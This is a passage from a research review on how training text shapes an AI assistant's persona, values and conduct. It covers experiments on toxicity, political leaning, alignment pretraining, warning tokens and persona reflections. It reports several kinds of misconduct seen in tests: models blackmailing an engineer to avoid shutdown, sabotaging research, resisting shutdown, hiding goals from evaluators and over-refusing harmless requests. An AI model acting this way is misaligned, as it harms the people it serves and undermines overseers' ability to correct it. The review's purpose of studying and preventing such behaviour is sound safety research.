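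Modern models still tend to caricature the past, putting too many thees and thous into nineteenth-century dialogue and making women exaggeratedly pious. talkie's default manner comes from its sources, while GPT-6 Astra adopts a manner when prompted and then returns to its own default. For a default persona, talkie's low score in free writing therefore matters less than the change in the probabilities it assigns to text.

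### Political leaning

Political opinions offer a more direct test of whether a corpus changes the views a model expresses. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues further trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 on news and Reddit text from the American left, centre and right. They measured the models' agreement with statements from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with one economic and one social scale. The models generally moved towards the leaning of the text, but most shifts were small. The researchers took the small shifts as a sign that brief further training does not easily undo what a model learned in pretraining.

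The same study also tested one kind of behaviour by using the RoBERTa variants to detect hate speech. Variants trained on left-leaning text were better at recognising hatred of minorities, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at recognising hatred of dominant groups such as white people. Overall accuracy changed little, so the average alone would not have shown this difference. The study's models were small and predated chat assistants, and RoBERTa doesn't write text.

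Open corpora later let researchers look for the same link in ordinary pretraining. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues classified documents sampled from the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family as Olmo 3. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, and political text was more common in pretraining than in post-training data. The prevailing stance in the data on a policy issue correlated strongly with models' positions on it.

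We would expect that correlation if models absorb the opinions of their sources, but there are other possible explanations. The people and models that supply post-training examples may share the prevailing opinions of the web, so post-training alone could produce much of the agreement. An automatic classifier also decides which documents lean left, and its errors may follow the same pattern as the models' opinions. A decisive study would pretrain two models on corpora with different political balances but the same subjects, then post-train both on the same non-political dialogues. It would also have to vary the task, because the task affected the country preferences that Trhlik and colleagues measured.

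### Toxic text

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered text. Removing toxic documents made the models write less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering for quality improved performance on most tasks but increased toxic generation, so developers can't assume that choosing higher-quality text will make a model more polite.

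Kenneth Li, Chen and colleagues studied this trade-off further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained models with about one billion parameters on C4 mixed with different amounts of 4chan text. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic, but it also gave them a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made the toxicity easier to remove. After the researchers steered the models' activations away from toxicity, a model trained on about 10% 4chan text was less toxic than one trained only on clean text and steered the same way.

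A model that has seen plenty of toxic text can learn to separate it from text that is merely informal or angry, so a strong correction for toxicity does less damage. Suppose a model represents toxicity and informality as two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 5 units away from informality. If the similarity is only 0.1, the same correction moves them 1 unit away from informality.

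The experiment supports including some toxic text only if the developer then corrects the model. Without that correction, the models trained on 4chan were more toxic by default. The result also comes from small models and covers only the tone of their text, as Detoxify scores do.

### From tone to conduct

There is less evidence that the mix of ordinary sources changes conduct. Most of it comes from fine-tuning on small datasets, which can have effects that are hard to guess from reading the data. For example, training on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7, a deployed assistant, made it more dishonest.

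To find many more such cases, they ran an automated search that produced 6,575 datasets, typically with about 150 prompts and answers each. Each dataset brought out one of eight behaviours, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. The search favoured datasets that looked like ordinary post-training data. Machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and predicted a behaviour that each would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets.

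Ye and colleagues searched for surprising effects, so their collection doesn't show how common these effects are in practice. They also fine-tuned existing models on question-and-answer pairs, which train the Assistant's turns directly. A web page in a pretraining corpus doesn't train those turns directly, and it is one of billions of documents. Still, their results weaken the common assumption that a developer can read a source, judge its tone and values, and expect the model to acquire only those.

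## Does what the training text says about AI change how the assistant behaves?

Modern web text contains a lot of material about AI that court documents and Victorian novels lack, including descriptions of films about murderous computers and research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. A model continuing a conversation as "an AI assistant" could draw on any of this material to predict what the assistant does next.

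### How a prediction could fulfil itself

Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, suggests that training a powerful model on text about powerful models with bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He calls this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing goals or taking actions that the developers did not want.

In pretraining, the model learns which actions tend to follow when a text describes an AI. Through out-of-context learning, it can use this later without the original text in its prompt. When a prompt or chat format then identifies the speaker as an AI, the model becomes more likely to act as AIs usually do in the training text. Post-training can correct this, but only in situations its examples cover or resemble.

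Some readers of the essay objected that a capable AI would work out that deception can be useful, whatever its developers removed from the training text. Turner replied that he worried that repeated statements that AIs deceive people could make a model more inclined to do it, not that the model would know deception exists. One objector mostly accepted this for current models, but doubted that it would matter for much more capable ones.

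Others worried that people would use the hypothesis to silence discussion of AI risk. Turner added a note saying that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that developers should change the training instead.

When Turner wrote the essay, most of the evidence came from taking finished models and training them further on documents about AI misconduct. He wanted to know whether such text would still have an effect when scattered through a pretraining corpus. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he described self-fulfilling misalignment as still "pretty hypothetical".

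### Four models trained on different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The models differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI.

The researchers first built the test by giving Claude Opus 4.5 articles, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety and having it write 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators.

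Other models wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news reports, research papers and film summaries, for each of the 2,671 dilemmas based on articles and podcasts. Each document was about an AI in a similar situation. In one set, the AI chose the good action and the document explained why it had rejected the bad one. In a second set, the AI chose the bad action. The researchers wrote no documents for the 1,503 dilemmas based on the textbook.

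One model was trained on ordinary text, and a second on text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus either the bad examples or the good ones, which made up about 1% of the tokens. All four then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The base models' prompts identified them as an AI. The post-trained models had a system prompt describing them as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

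| Text about AI in training | Base model, matched dilemmas | Base model, textbook dilemmas | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to dilemmas for which the researchers had written no documents and persisted after post-training. The post-trained rate on matched dilemmas was 9% with good examples alone and 7% when AI text was also removed, so a developer who adds good examples may gain little from filtering.

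Filtering out text about AI made the base model choose fewer bad actions, but the experiment doesn't show that stories about dangerous AIs were responsible. The filter removed almost any page that mentioned an AI company or used a term such as "large language model", whether or not the page was negative. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers. The result therefore supports a broader claim than Turner's. Isolating the effect of the negative pages would require removing them and keeping the neutral ones.

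Each full training run cost about $35,000, so Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds. Their error bars therefore cover only variation between prompt formats. A drop from 45% to 9% is unlikely to be noise, but smaller gaps, such as 45% versus 51%, are less certain.

### What the multiple-choice scores measure

The ordinary base model made the bad choice 45% of the time, and the model trained on bad examples made it 51% of the time. Both figures are close to the 50% that random guessing between two options would produce, so neither shows a general preference for misconduct. The models may not have been guessing, though, since strong preferences that differ from one dilemma to the next could also average out near 50%.

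Small models also tend to favour whichever option comes first. Tice and colleagues presented every dilemma in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. If a model answers a share b of the dilemmas by position, and chooses the bad action at a rate m in the rest, its measured rate is

r = b/2 + (1 − b)m

Suppose, for illustration, that position decided 60% of the ordinary model's answers. A measured rate of 45% would then mean that it chose the bad action in 37.5% of the remaining dilemmas. The ordinary model had the strongest position bias, which may explain part of its gap from the other models. By the same formula, the model with the best result, 9%, can have answered at most 18% of the dilemmas by position, so the good examples must have taught it a real preference for the good answers.

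Choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question is still far from behaving well in a long task. The bad action in these dilemmas is easy to identify. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the test is simple and say their models are too weak for realistic tasks involving tools.

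The synthetic documents also resemble the test. The researchers wrote them about dilemmas used in the test. The textbook dilemmas had no documents of their own, but the same model wrote both sets of questions, and they covered many of the same subjects. A comparison with other examples of good AI behavior suggests that this resemblance matters. The researchers trained a model on public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The stories reduced bad choices much less than the synthetic documents did. This may be because only a small part of a novel describes how the AI behaves, or because kindness in these stories has little bearing on whether to deceive an evaluator.

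The effect on the wider default persona was small. In a multiple-choice personality test, the four base models differed little on the Big Five traits. The model trained on good examples scored lower than the ordinary one on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of these differences. The documents seem to have taught the model what an AI does in a safety dilemma without noticeably changing its character.

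They also gave no protection against emergent misalignment. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports, all four developed broader misconduct. Further training on ordinary code and multiple-choice questions did not much change how often the models made bad choices. The researchers saw no sign of the return to a pretrained state that Ji and colleagues had described.

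Better ordinary training might achieve much of the same benefit. With the same system prompt, the finished OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models of about the same size chose the bad action 8% and 13% of the time, without training on any of these documents. They had more training than Tice and colleagues' models, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it leaves open whether good examples in pretraining would add much to a stronger training recipe. The post-training in the main experiment was a weak point of comparison because its safety data mostly concerned users' requests for harmful content, while the test was about an AI's own deception and pursuit of power. If the persona account is right, pretraining should matter most for behavior that post-training barely covers.

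### Why did bad examples lead to a better assistant?

The model trained on bad examples chose the bad action in 21% of matched dilemmas after post-training, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. It also did better under every other system prompt. These results count against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which more text about bad AIs produces a worse assistant.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, much as 4chan text made toxicity easier to remove from Li and colleagues' models. But the result changed when Tice and colleagues added the documents late, training the models on about 500 million synthetic tokens during midtraining or just after it, instead of 5.5 billion spread over the whole run. The table covers matched dilemmas.

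| When the documents were added | Good examples, base | Good examples, post-trained | Bad examples, base | Bad examples, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| During midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| Just after midtraining | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

When the bad examples came late in training, the base model clearly preferred the bad action, choosing it well over 50% of the time. The resulting assistant also chose it more often than the ordinary model, which did so 34% of the time. These runs are the study's best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, and they show that a preference for bad actions can survive post-training.

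If bad examples helped by giving the model a clearer idea of misconduct, they should perhaps have helped when they came late as well. The late models may have had too few examples, or too little training afterwards, to form that idea. With or without this explanation, it is hard to say why the model that trained on bad examples throughout chose far fewer bad actions after the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of bad examples had not changed. There was only one run of each kind, so the apparent benefit could also be due to chance.

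The table also bears on a dispute over whether good examples work because they come early or because of what they contain. Adding them just after midtraining, with less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens, produced an assistant about as good as adding them throughout, so early placement seems unnecessary. The study didn't train any model on the examples after post-training, so it can't show whether they have to come before it.

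All these versions lost some ability. The average score across seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when good examples appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared late. The drop was uneven, and some of it could be natural variation between runs.

### Could training on good examples backfire?

A capable model might recognise that its developers wrote thousands of similar documents about virtuous AIs to influence it. It could then learn that developers try to manipulate AIs, and its suspicion might be as persistent as the good character was meant to be. Such recognition is plausible, since Slocum and colleagues' models could easily identify synthetic documents as untrustworthy when asked, but nobody has shown that it leads a model to distrust developers.

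Developers could reduce this risk by labelling the documents as stories written for training. The label might weaken the documents' effect. But warnings did little to stop Slocum and colleagues' models from believing plausible claims, and a story about how an AI ought to behave can serve as an example even if it isn't true. Avoiding synthetic documents would not remove the worry, because ordinary post-training is also meant to shape the assistant's character.

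Filtering out text about AI misbehavior also has risks. A model that has never read about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) may not know that developers object to it. If reinforcement learning then accidentally rewards such an exploit, the model has less information to help it treat the exploit as a narrow mistake. A model that doesn't know how AIs go wrong would also be less useful to people trying to prevent such failures. The examples of good AI behavior in *Alignment Pretraining* keep this information, because the AI often considers the bad action before rejecting it.

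### Documents about values

The synthetic documents used by Tice and colleagues closely matched their test. Anthropic tried documents less closely related to the behaviour it wanted to change. In some fictional tests, Claude 4 models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that the main cause was a gap in post-training. The safety data consisted mostly of ordinary chats, while the tests gave the model control of tools such as email. They think the model treated the tests as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining.

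In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 reportedly sabotaged cancer research more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The result suggests that safety training had become partly tied to the name, but it doesn't show that science fiction caused the sabotage under the other names.

To change those expectations, Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on model-written stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. They then trained the models on a small set of general chats. The stories were clearly fictional and did not focus on blackmail or similar tests, but 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misconduct. A larger collection that also included documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

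These results partly answer the objection that training on the documents is only practice for the test. They also suggest that fiction can work, although a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion had little effect on Tice and colleagues' models. Kutasov and colleagues' stories often describe the AI's reasoning and how it handles criticism or a difficult conversation, so they may contain more information about its character. The researchers say they don't know which features matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. The baseline model in the story experiment skipped the document stage, so a model trained on the same amount of unrelated fiction would be a useful control.

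Other training on reasons also generalized well. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, keeping only answers in which the assistant behaved properly. Misconduct fell from 22% to 15%. When the answers included the ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. Training on three million tokens of chats in which the assistant advised users about the users' own dilemmas reduced it to about 1%, and that model also did better in a broader automated audit. Training on cases close to the test improved the test score but did not improve the audit results as much.

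The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model. But a model trained on the documents still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. It had learned about a character called Claude without fully applying that knowledge to the speaker whose words it was writing, much as GPT-3 could recite the description of Pangolin more easily than act on it.

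A smaller experiment found that the effects of document training could wear off quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 documents that linked compassion for animals with being a helpful, harmless and honest AI. They trained another copy on a similar number of chats in which an assistant gave compassionate answers. A language model then graded both models' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

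| Further training on ordinary chats | Trained on documents | Trained on chats about animals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents had a large lead over the model trained on chats at first, but the lead almost disappeared with further training. The comparison was also unequal, because the first model learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second from only 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe the documents' effect as more robust than that of the chats, but their scores don't support this, because the first model lost most of its advantage while the second improved.

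Tice and colleagues' results lasted through much more post-training than Brazilek and Tidmarsh's did. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, since they started from a model that was already an assistant. But they also found that ordinary chat training greatly reduced compassion in an experiment that started from a base model. The number of documents may matter more, since even the late versions in *Alignment Pretraining* used about 100 times as many synthetic tokens as Brazilek and Tidmarsh did.

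Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment on base models is more informative about how text on AI affects an assistant. They compared two sets of 5,400 documents about welfare. One presented compassion as typical of AI assistants, and the other did not mention AI. The first set made the model noticeably more compassionate towards animals. This fits the idea that a description has more influence when it names the kind of character the model will later write, though the two sets may have differed in other ways.

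Some of the change extended to subjects that the documents never mentioned. Training on documents about animal welfare increased the model's compassion towards humans, compared with training on documents about urban density, and the increase remained after later chat training. Compassion for animals and compassion for humans may be linked closely enough in ordinary text that learning one strengthens the other.

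Such transfer can't be expected in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, with newer models to judge from. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues had also found that training on cases close to a test can improve little besides the result on that test, and they selected their best methods after trying many datasets. Their successes show that values can carry over from documents to conduct, but a developer can't assume that a particular set of documents will have this effect.

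### Assistant transcripts on the web

The web now contains the words of real assistants as well as descriptions of imaginary ones. People post chatbot conversations on forums, quote them in articles and publish chatbots' answers without attribution. Brazilek and Tidmarsh argue that the default persona increasingly reflects what users write about their chatbot interactions. They don't measure this, but pretraining teaches a model to predict such text, and a transcript is much closer to the Assistant's task than a summary of a film about AI is.

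The most visible sign of this influence is that models misidentify themselves. After DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, users found that it often called itself ChatGPT. If 90% of the answers to "Which model are you?" in a pretraining corpus name ChatGPT, a base model trained on that corpus should name ChatGPT about 90% of the time, regardless of who trained it. A few post-training examples can teach it a new name, because the question is narrow and easy to recognise. They would do much less to change habits of tone or formatting learned from the same text.

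When a model calls itself by another assistant's name, the mistake doesn't show how that assistant's transcripts got into the training data. The developer may have collected them by accident from the web, or deliberately trained on a competitor's answers. The same uncertainty applies when two models write similarly, as Kimi K3 and Claude do.

Developers can filter out pages that contain telltale phrases, such as "As an AI language model", or the name of another company's assistant. A thorough filter can also remove useful text. Tice and colleagues designed a keyword filter to catch all 230 sample documents about conflict between humans and other intelligent beings while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. It flagged 9.3%, including a news report about military ethics that mentioned a robot for finding land mines. A narrower filter would keep more useful text, but it would miss a chatbot's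 answer pasted into a blog without the usual phrases. Replacing the other assistant's name with the name of the developer's own assistant would correct the identity but leave the other assistant's manner in the text.

Removing transcripts by date is simpler, since ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. A base model trained only on earlier text has to construct an assistant from fiction, help desks, interviews and a few early chatbots, while one trained on later text can imitate ChatGPT directly. DCLM, the main corpus in *Alignment Pretraining*, consists of web pages crawled before 2023, so most of its "ordinary" text about AI predates ChatGPT. The current web might produce a better default persona, because it contains many polite answers from assistants, or a worse one, because it also contains reports of their misconduct.

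Comparing released base models from the two periods can't settle this, because the later ones are usually larger and often had instructions and answers added in midtraining, as Olmo 3 did. A fair test would train one model on crawls from before ChatGPT, a second on the same number of tokens from recent crawls, and a third on recent crawls without the transcripts. If the second model wrote more like a modern assistant than the first did, and the third did not, the transcripts would be the likely cause. If the second and third both differed from the first in the same way, the difference would more likely come from what people now write about AI.

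## Can developers mark training text to choose the assistant's character?

Developers can label training text by its quality or harmfulness, or mark passages as the words of a particular speaker. They usually care more about whether the assistant should write like a document than about where the document came from. A source tag is an imperfect guide to this, because encyclopedias and forums both contain a mix of good and bad passages. After labeling the text, developers decide which label, if any, to give the model when it talks to users.

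### Good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a simple form of this marking on models with 124 million parameters. They scored every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of text with Detoxify, then put a "bad" token before the more toxic sentences and a "good" token before the rest. When they started the model's output with the "good" token, the text it generated had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training.

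Unlike MeCo, this method includes the labels in the loss. With xᵢ for a sentence and cᵢ for its label, the model minimises

−Σᵢ [log p(cᵢ | earlier text) + log p(xᵢ | cᵢ, earlier text)]

The model therefore learns to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad, and could write a "bad" token itself and follow it with an insult. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which describes the experiments in more detail, explains that the researchers prevented this by setting the probability of both tokens to zero during generation. It also conjectures that these models matched GPT-3's predictions less well because unlabelled text was unfamiliar to them. The good default therefore depends on the developer supplying the "good" token. Korbak and colleagues mention later work that labelled only a fraction of the pretraining text and still reduced toxicity.

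Labels worked better when they were present from the start. In a second experiment, the researchers labelled sentences that contained personal information, such as email addresses. The score for leaked information was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. But the models could still produce the kind of text marked with the "bad" token. When another model searched for prompts that caused bad output, the scores kept rising over ten rounds.

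### Marking only the harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) marked only harmful text, so an ordinary prompt looks like the safe part of the training data. They inserted a warning token at about 5% of positions, chosen at random, in harmful passages and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the result.

The model learns to predict the warning token, so the token's probability serves as a running estimate of harm. During generation, the token is hidden from the user, and a search procedure uses its probability to choose among several possible continuations. The procedure discards the half in which the token is most likely to come next and keeps the most probable of the rest.

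Maini and colleagues also changed the text itself. They rewrote mildly harmful pages as careful explanations, turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and added moral lessons. They then trained the models further on school mathematics, because even harmless training can weaken an assistant's safety. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this training.

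| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the pages rated safest | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tokens as well | 8.4% |

The researchers also report a rate of about 30% for a model trained with the warning token only in post-training, and conclude that the token has to appear in pretraining. But that model had ordinary pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons. The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% is a better estimate of the token's effect, though the search procedure may account for some of that drop.

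Extra caution may also explain part of the result. Minder and colleagues found that the released model refused 33.2% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, about twice the rate of their own models of the same size. When they gave its base model their own post-training, refusals fell to 17.3% but more attacks succeeded. Maini and colleagues had not found excessive refusals in their own test of harmless requests.

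### Tagging or removing text

Removing harmful text is simpler than labelling it, but in the table above, training only on the safest pages made the model comply more often. Maini and colleagues think that a model with no experience of harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The earlier experiments, in which training on 4chan text made toxicity easier to remove, are consistent with this. But a corpus of only the safest pages is also less varied, which could contribute to the result, and the five-point difference comes from a single comparison.

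The strongest evidence for removing text concerns knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens from the training text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the computing power. The models trained without medical tokens also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so a lack of exposure doesn't always make refusal harder to teach.

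Whether to tag or remove text therefore depends on what the developer wants to prevent. If nobody should be able to get certain knowledge from the model, even by training it further, a tag is a poor safeguard because the model still has the knowledge. But a developer who wants to prevent rudeness wants to change only the assistant's default behaviour and keep its knowledge, because it still has to recognise and translate insults.

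In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) tried to get this result for hazardous biology. They put a special token before hazardous sentences and continued training several existing models on the marked text. They then trained each model to answer hazardous questions when its answer started with the token, and to refuse them otherwise. The token never appears when the model is in use. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a model with 14 billion parameters.

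| Training | Hazardous questions | General and biological knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusals only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Refusals, plus marked text and answers | 17.9% | 74.2% |

When trained on refusals alone, the model refused 97 of 166 neighbouring questions about virology, compared with 33 when the training also included the marked answers. Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it retains knowledge of the hazardous material, and in their experiments the models that retained more of this knowledge did refuse more selectively. Marking the sentences in the corpus was only part of the method. The model scored 0.83 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness with the marked sentences and 0.70 without them, while training on refusals alone gave 0.42. The method assumes that the developer controls the token, so it offers no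 protection once someone else has the model's weights.

A developer could also leave harmful passages in the input but exclude them from the loss, so that the model reads them without learning to write them. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows a limit of this approach. Replacing about a tenth of the tokens in a corpus with plausible wrong ones made the trained models worse at predicting clean text. Excluding the wrong tokens from the loss repaired none of the damage, while keeping them in the loss but flagging them in the input repaired about 40%. The model still used the excluded tokens as context for the words that followed, and only the flag let it discount them. The study only measured prediction, but a model might similarly learn what usually follows an insult even if it is never trained to produce the insult.

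### Writing the assistant into pretraining

Labels for quality and harm mark what a model should avoid, but they don't specify the Assistant's character. Minder and colleagues tried to supply that character during pretraining, with a method they call Synthetic Persona Pretraining. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and the use of power. They then had a model write short first-person comments on web pages, as an assistant with those values would.

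The researchers started with 500 billion tokens of web text. They chose every page that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal amount of other text, about 51 million documents or 10% of the total. The comment, which they call a reflection, appears at a random point in the page and responds only to the text before it. A special assistant token precedes it. The model learns to predict both the page and the reflection, but not the token. It can't use the reflection when predicting the rest of the page, so it still learns how the original page continued.

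A reflection averages 53 tokens, and together they make up only 0.55% of the training text. Generating them still took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as training a 3-billion-parameter model on the finished corpus. In post-training, the same assistant token opens each of the Assistant's turns, so the model has already been trained on millions of examples of what the speaker after that token values.

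The classifier was inaccurate. Claude Opus 4.6 checked 975 pages that the classifier had put in its most harmful category, and rated 61% of them benign and only 2.7% severely harmful. These errors matter little for the reflections, since harmless pages receive reflections too. They matter more for the comparison model, which was trained on data with the harmful pages filtered out. The filter must have removed a lot of harmless text, so that model is a weak test of filtering.

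After identical post-training, the 3-billion-parameter model with reflections throughout chose the action that fitted the constitution in 66.7% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. Guessing would give 25%. It also chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often in dilemmas about risky AI behaviour, which the reflections did not target. Its choices gave the highest priority to truthfulness and justice, while the ordinary model's favoured learning and creativity.

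Dilemmas about whether an AI should let people modify it were an exception, since the ordinary model made the fewest risky choices on them. Minder and colleagues don't explain this, but a persona with firmer values may be more inclined to protect them. A developer who wants an assistant to accept correction would need to check for this effect.

Experiments with a smaller model suggest that the first-person voice matters. When third-person comments or plain summaries replaced the first-person reflections, the model scored about the same on the constitution questions as one given ordinary training. This fits the idea that the model learns a persona, though the five main models of that size scored low, between 26% and 37%.

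### Early or late reflections

Minder and colleagues tested the effect of timing by training another model on the same reflections but adding them only at the end of pretraining. The table shows how many percentage points better the model with early reflections did.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices in dilemmas | about 4 | about 19 |
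| Harder constitution questions | about 7 | about 14 |

Late reflections were enough to protect against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around an assistant's safety training) and sometimes worked better than early ones. Early exposure seems to matter more for choices in unfamiliar situations than for refusing harmful requests.

The growth with scale is promising but uncertain. All five smaller models made risky choices on the dilemmas at rates between 62.7% and 67.0%, so a four-point advantage at that size may be noise. The larger models had more parameters, more text and more reflections, and any of these could explain the bigger gap. The published confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

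Besides their timing, early and late reflections also differed in what the model trained on. With early reflections, it trained on the pages and reflections together. In the late stage, it trained only on the reflections, with the pages as context. When the researchers left harmful pages out of the loss in a smaller model with early reflections, its score on the constitution questions fell close to that of a model with ordinary training. Late reflections may therefore do worse partly because the model doesn't train on the pages alongside them.

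Tice and colleagues' good examples worked about as well when added late in training, but those examples closely matched the test, while the reflections commented on ordinary web pages. Early training may matter more when values must carry over to new situations, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of text directly.

### Why post-training has to match the persona

Before post-training, the early reflections reduced risky choices by only 2.8 points compared with ordinary training. The 18.2-point gap appeared after post-training on 300,000 conversations. The model that wrote the reflections also wrote the Assistant's answers in these conversations. The answers follow the same constitution, include similar first-person reflections and cite the constitution's articles. When Minder and colleagues instead used the original answers to the same requests, the model's choices in the dilemmas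 no longer reflected the values from pretraining. They call the connection between the Assistant and the pretrained persona *persona binding*.

The persona selection model explains why this connection needs matching answers in post-training. As an invented example, suppose the synthetic persona starts with a 20% chance of being the Assistant, and each matching answer is three times as likely from that persona as from the alternatives. After five such answers, its odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 3⁵ ≈ 61, a probability of 98%. If each answer is instead three times as likely from an ordinary chatbot, the probability falls to 0.1%. Post-training could therefore discard a persona that pretraining had taught well.

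Using the assistant token in post-training instead of an ordinary chat label changed the results only slightly, so the binding seems to come mostly from the content and style of the answers.

Another test shows more directly that pretraining still affects the model after post-training. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model requests to which that article applied. Across five articles, the model with early reflections still cited the relevant article at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never cited it.

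Further training on chemistry weakened the values of all the models, though those with early reflections kept their lead. It weakened protection against harmful requests much more. Direct harmful requests had succeeded about 2% of the time, and now succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time. The rate returned to about 2% when the researchers mixed in a small amount of the original safety data. Post-training used only example answers, so it is unknown whether the persona would survive reinforcement learning.

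### Asking for bad conduct during training

Sometimes useful post-training data also teaches a model something bad, and developers can't separate the two. With inoculation prompting, the method in the earlier experiment with insecure code, they label the bad behaviour with an instruction that asks for it, then remove the instruction before people use the model.

Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training leaves the model with less to learn. For a choice between possible answers, the cross-entropy loss pushes up the score of the training answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the instruction raises a bad answer's probability from 5% to 80%, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.20. On the persona account, bad advice given on request is also little evidence of a bad character.

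The model may also attach whatever it learns to any text that is always present during training. Lee and colleagues describe an analysis by Riché and Warncke, who found that fixed phrases with no relevant meaning reproduced a substantial share of the benefit, and that rewording the instruction usually reduced that benefit. If the model does learn this way, it could show good habits, as well as bad ones, only when the instruction is present. Developers who use the method should vary the wording and check that the useful part of the training still carries over.

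### Inventing a token for bad conduct

Another weakness of an ordinary instruction is that users' prompts can also contain its words. O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid this by replacing the instruction with an invented token, which nobody would type by accident and which a developer can stop the model from writing. The token means nothing to the model at first, so the model has to learn its meaning during midtraining.

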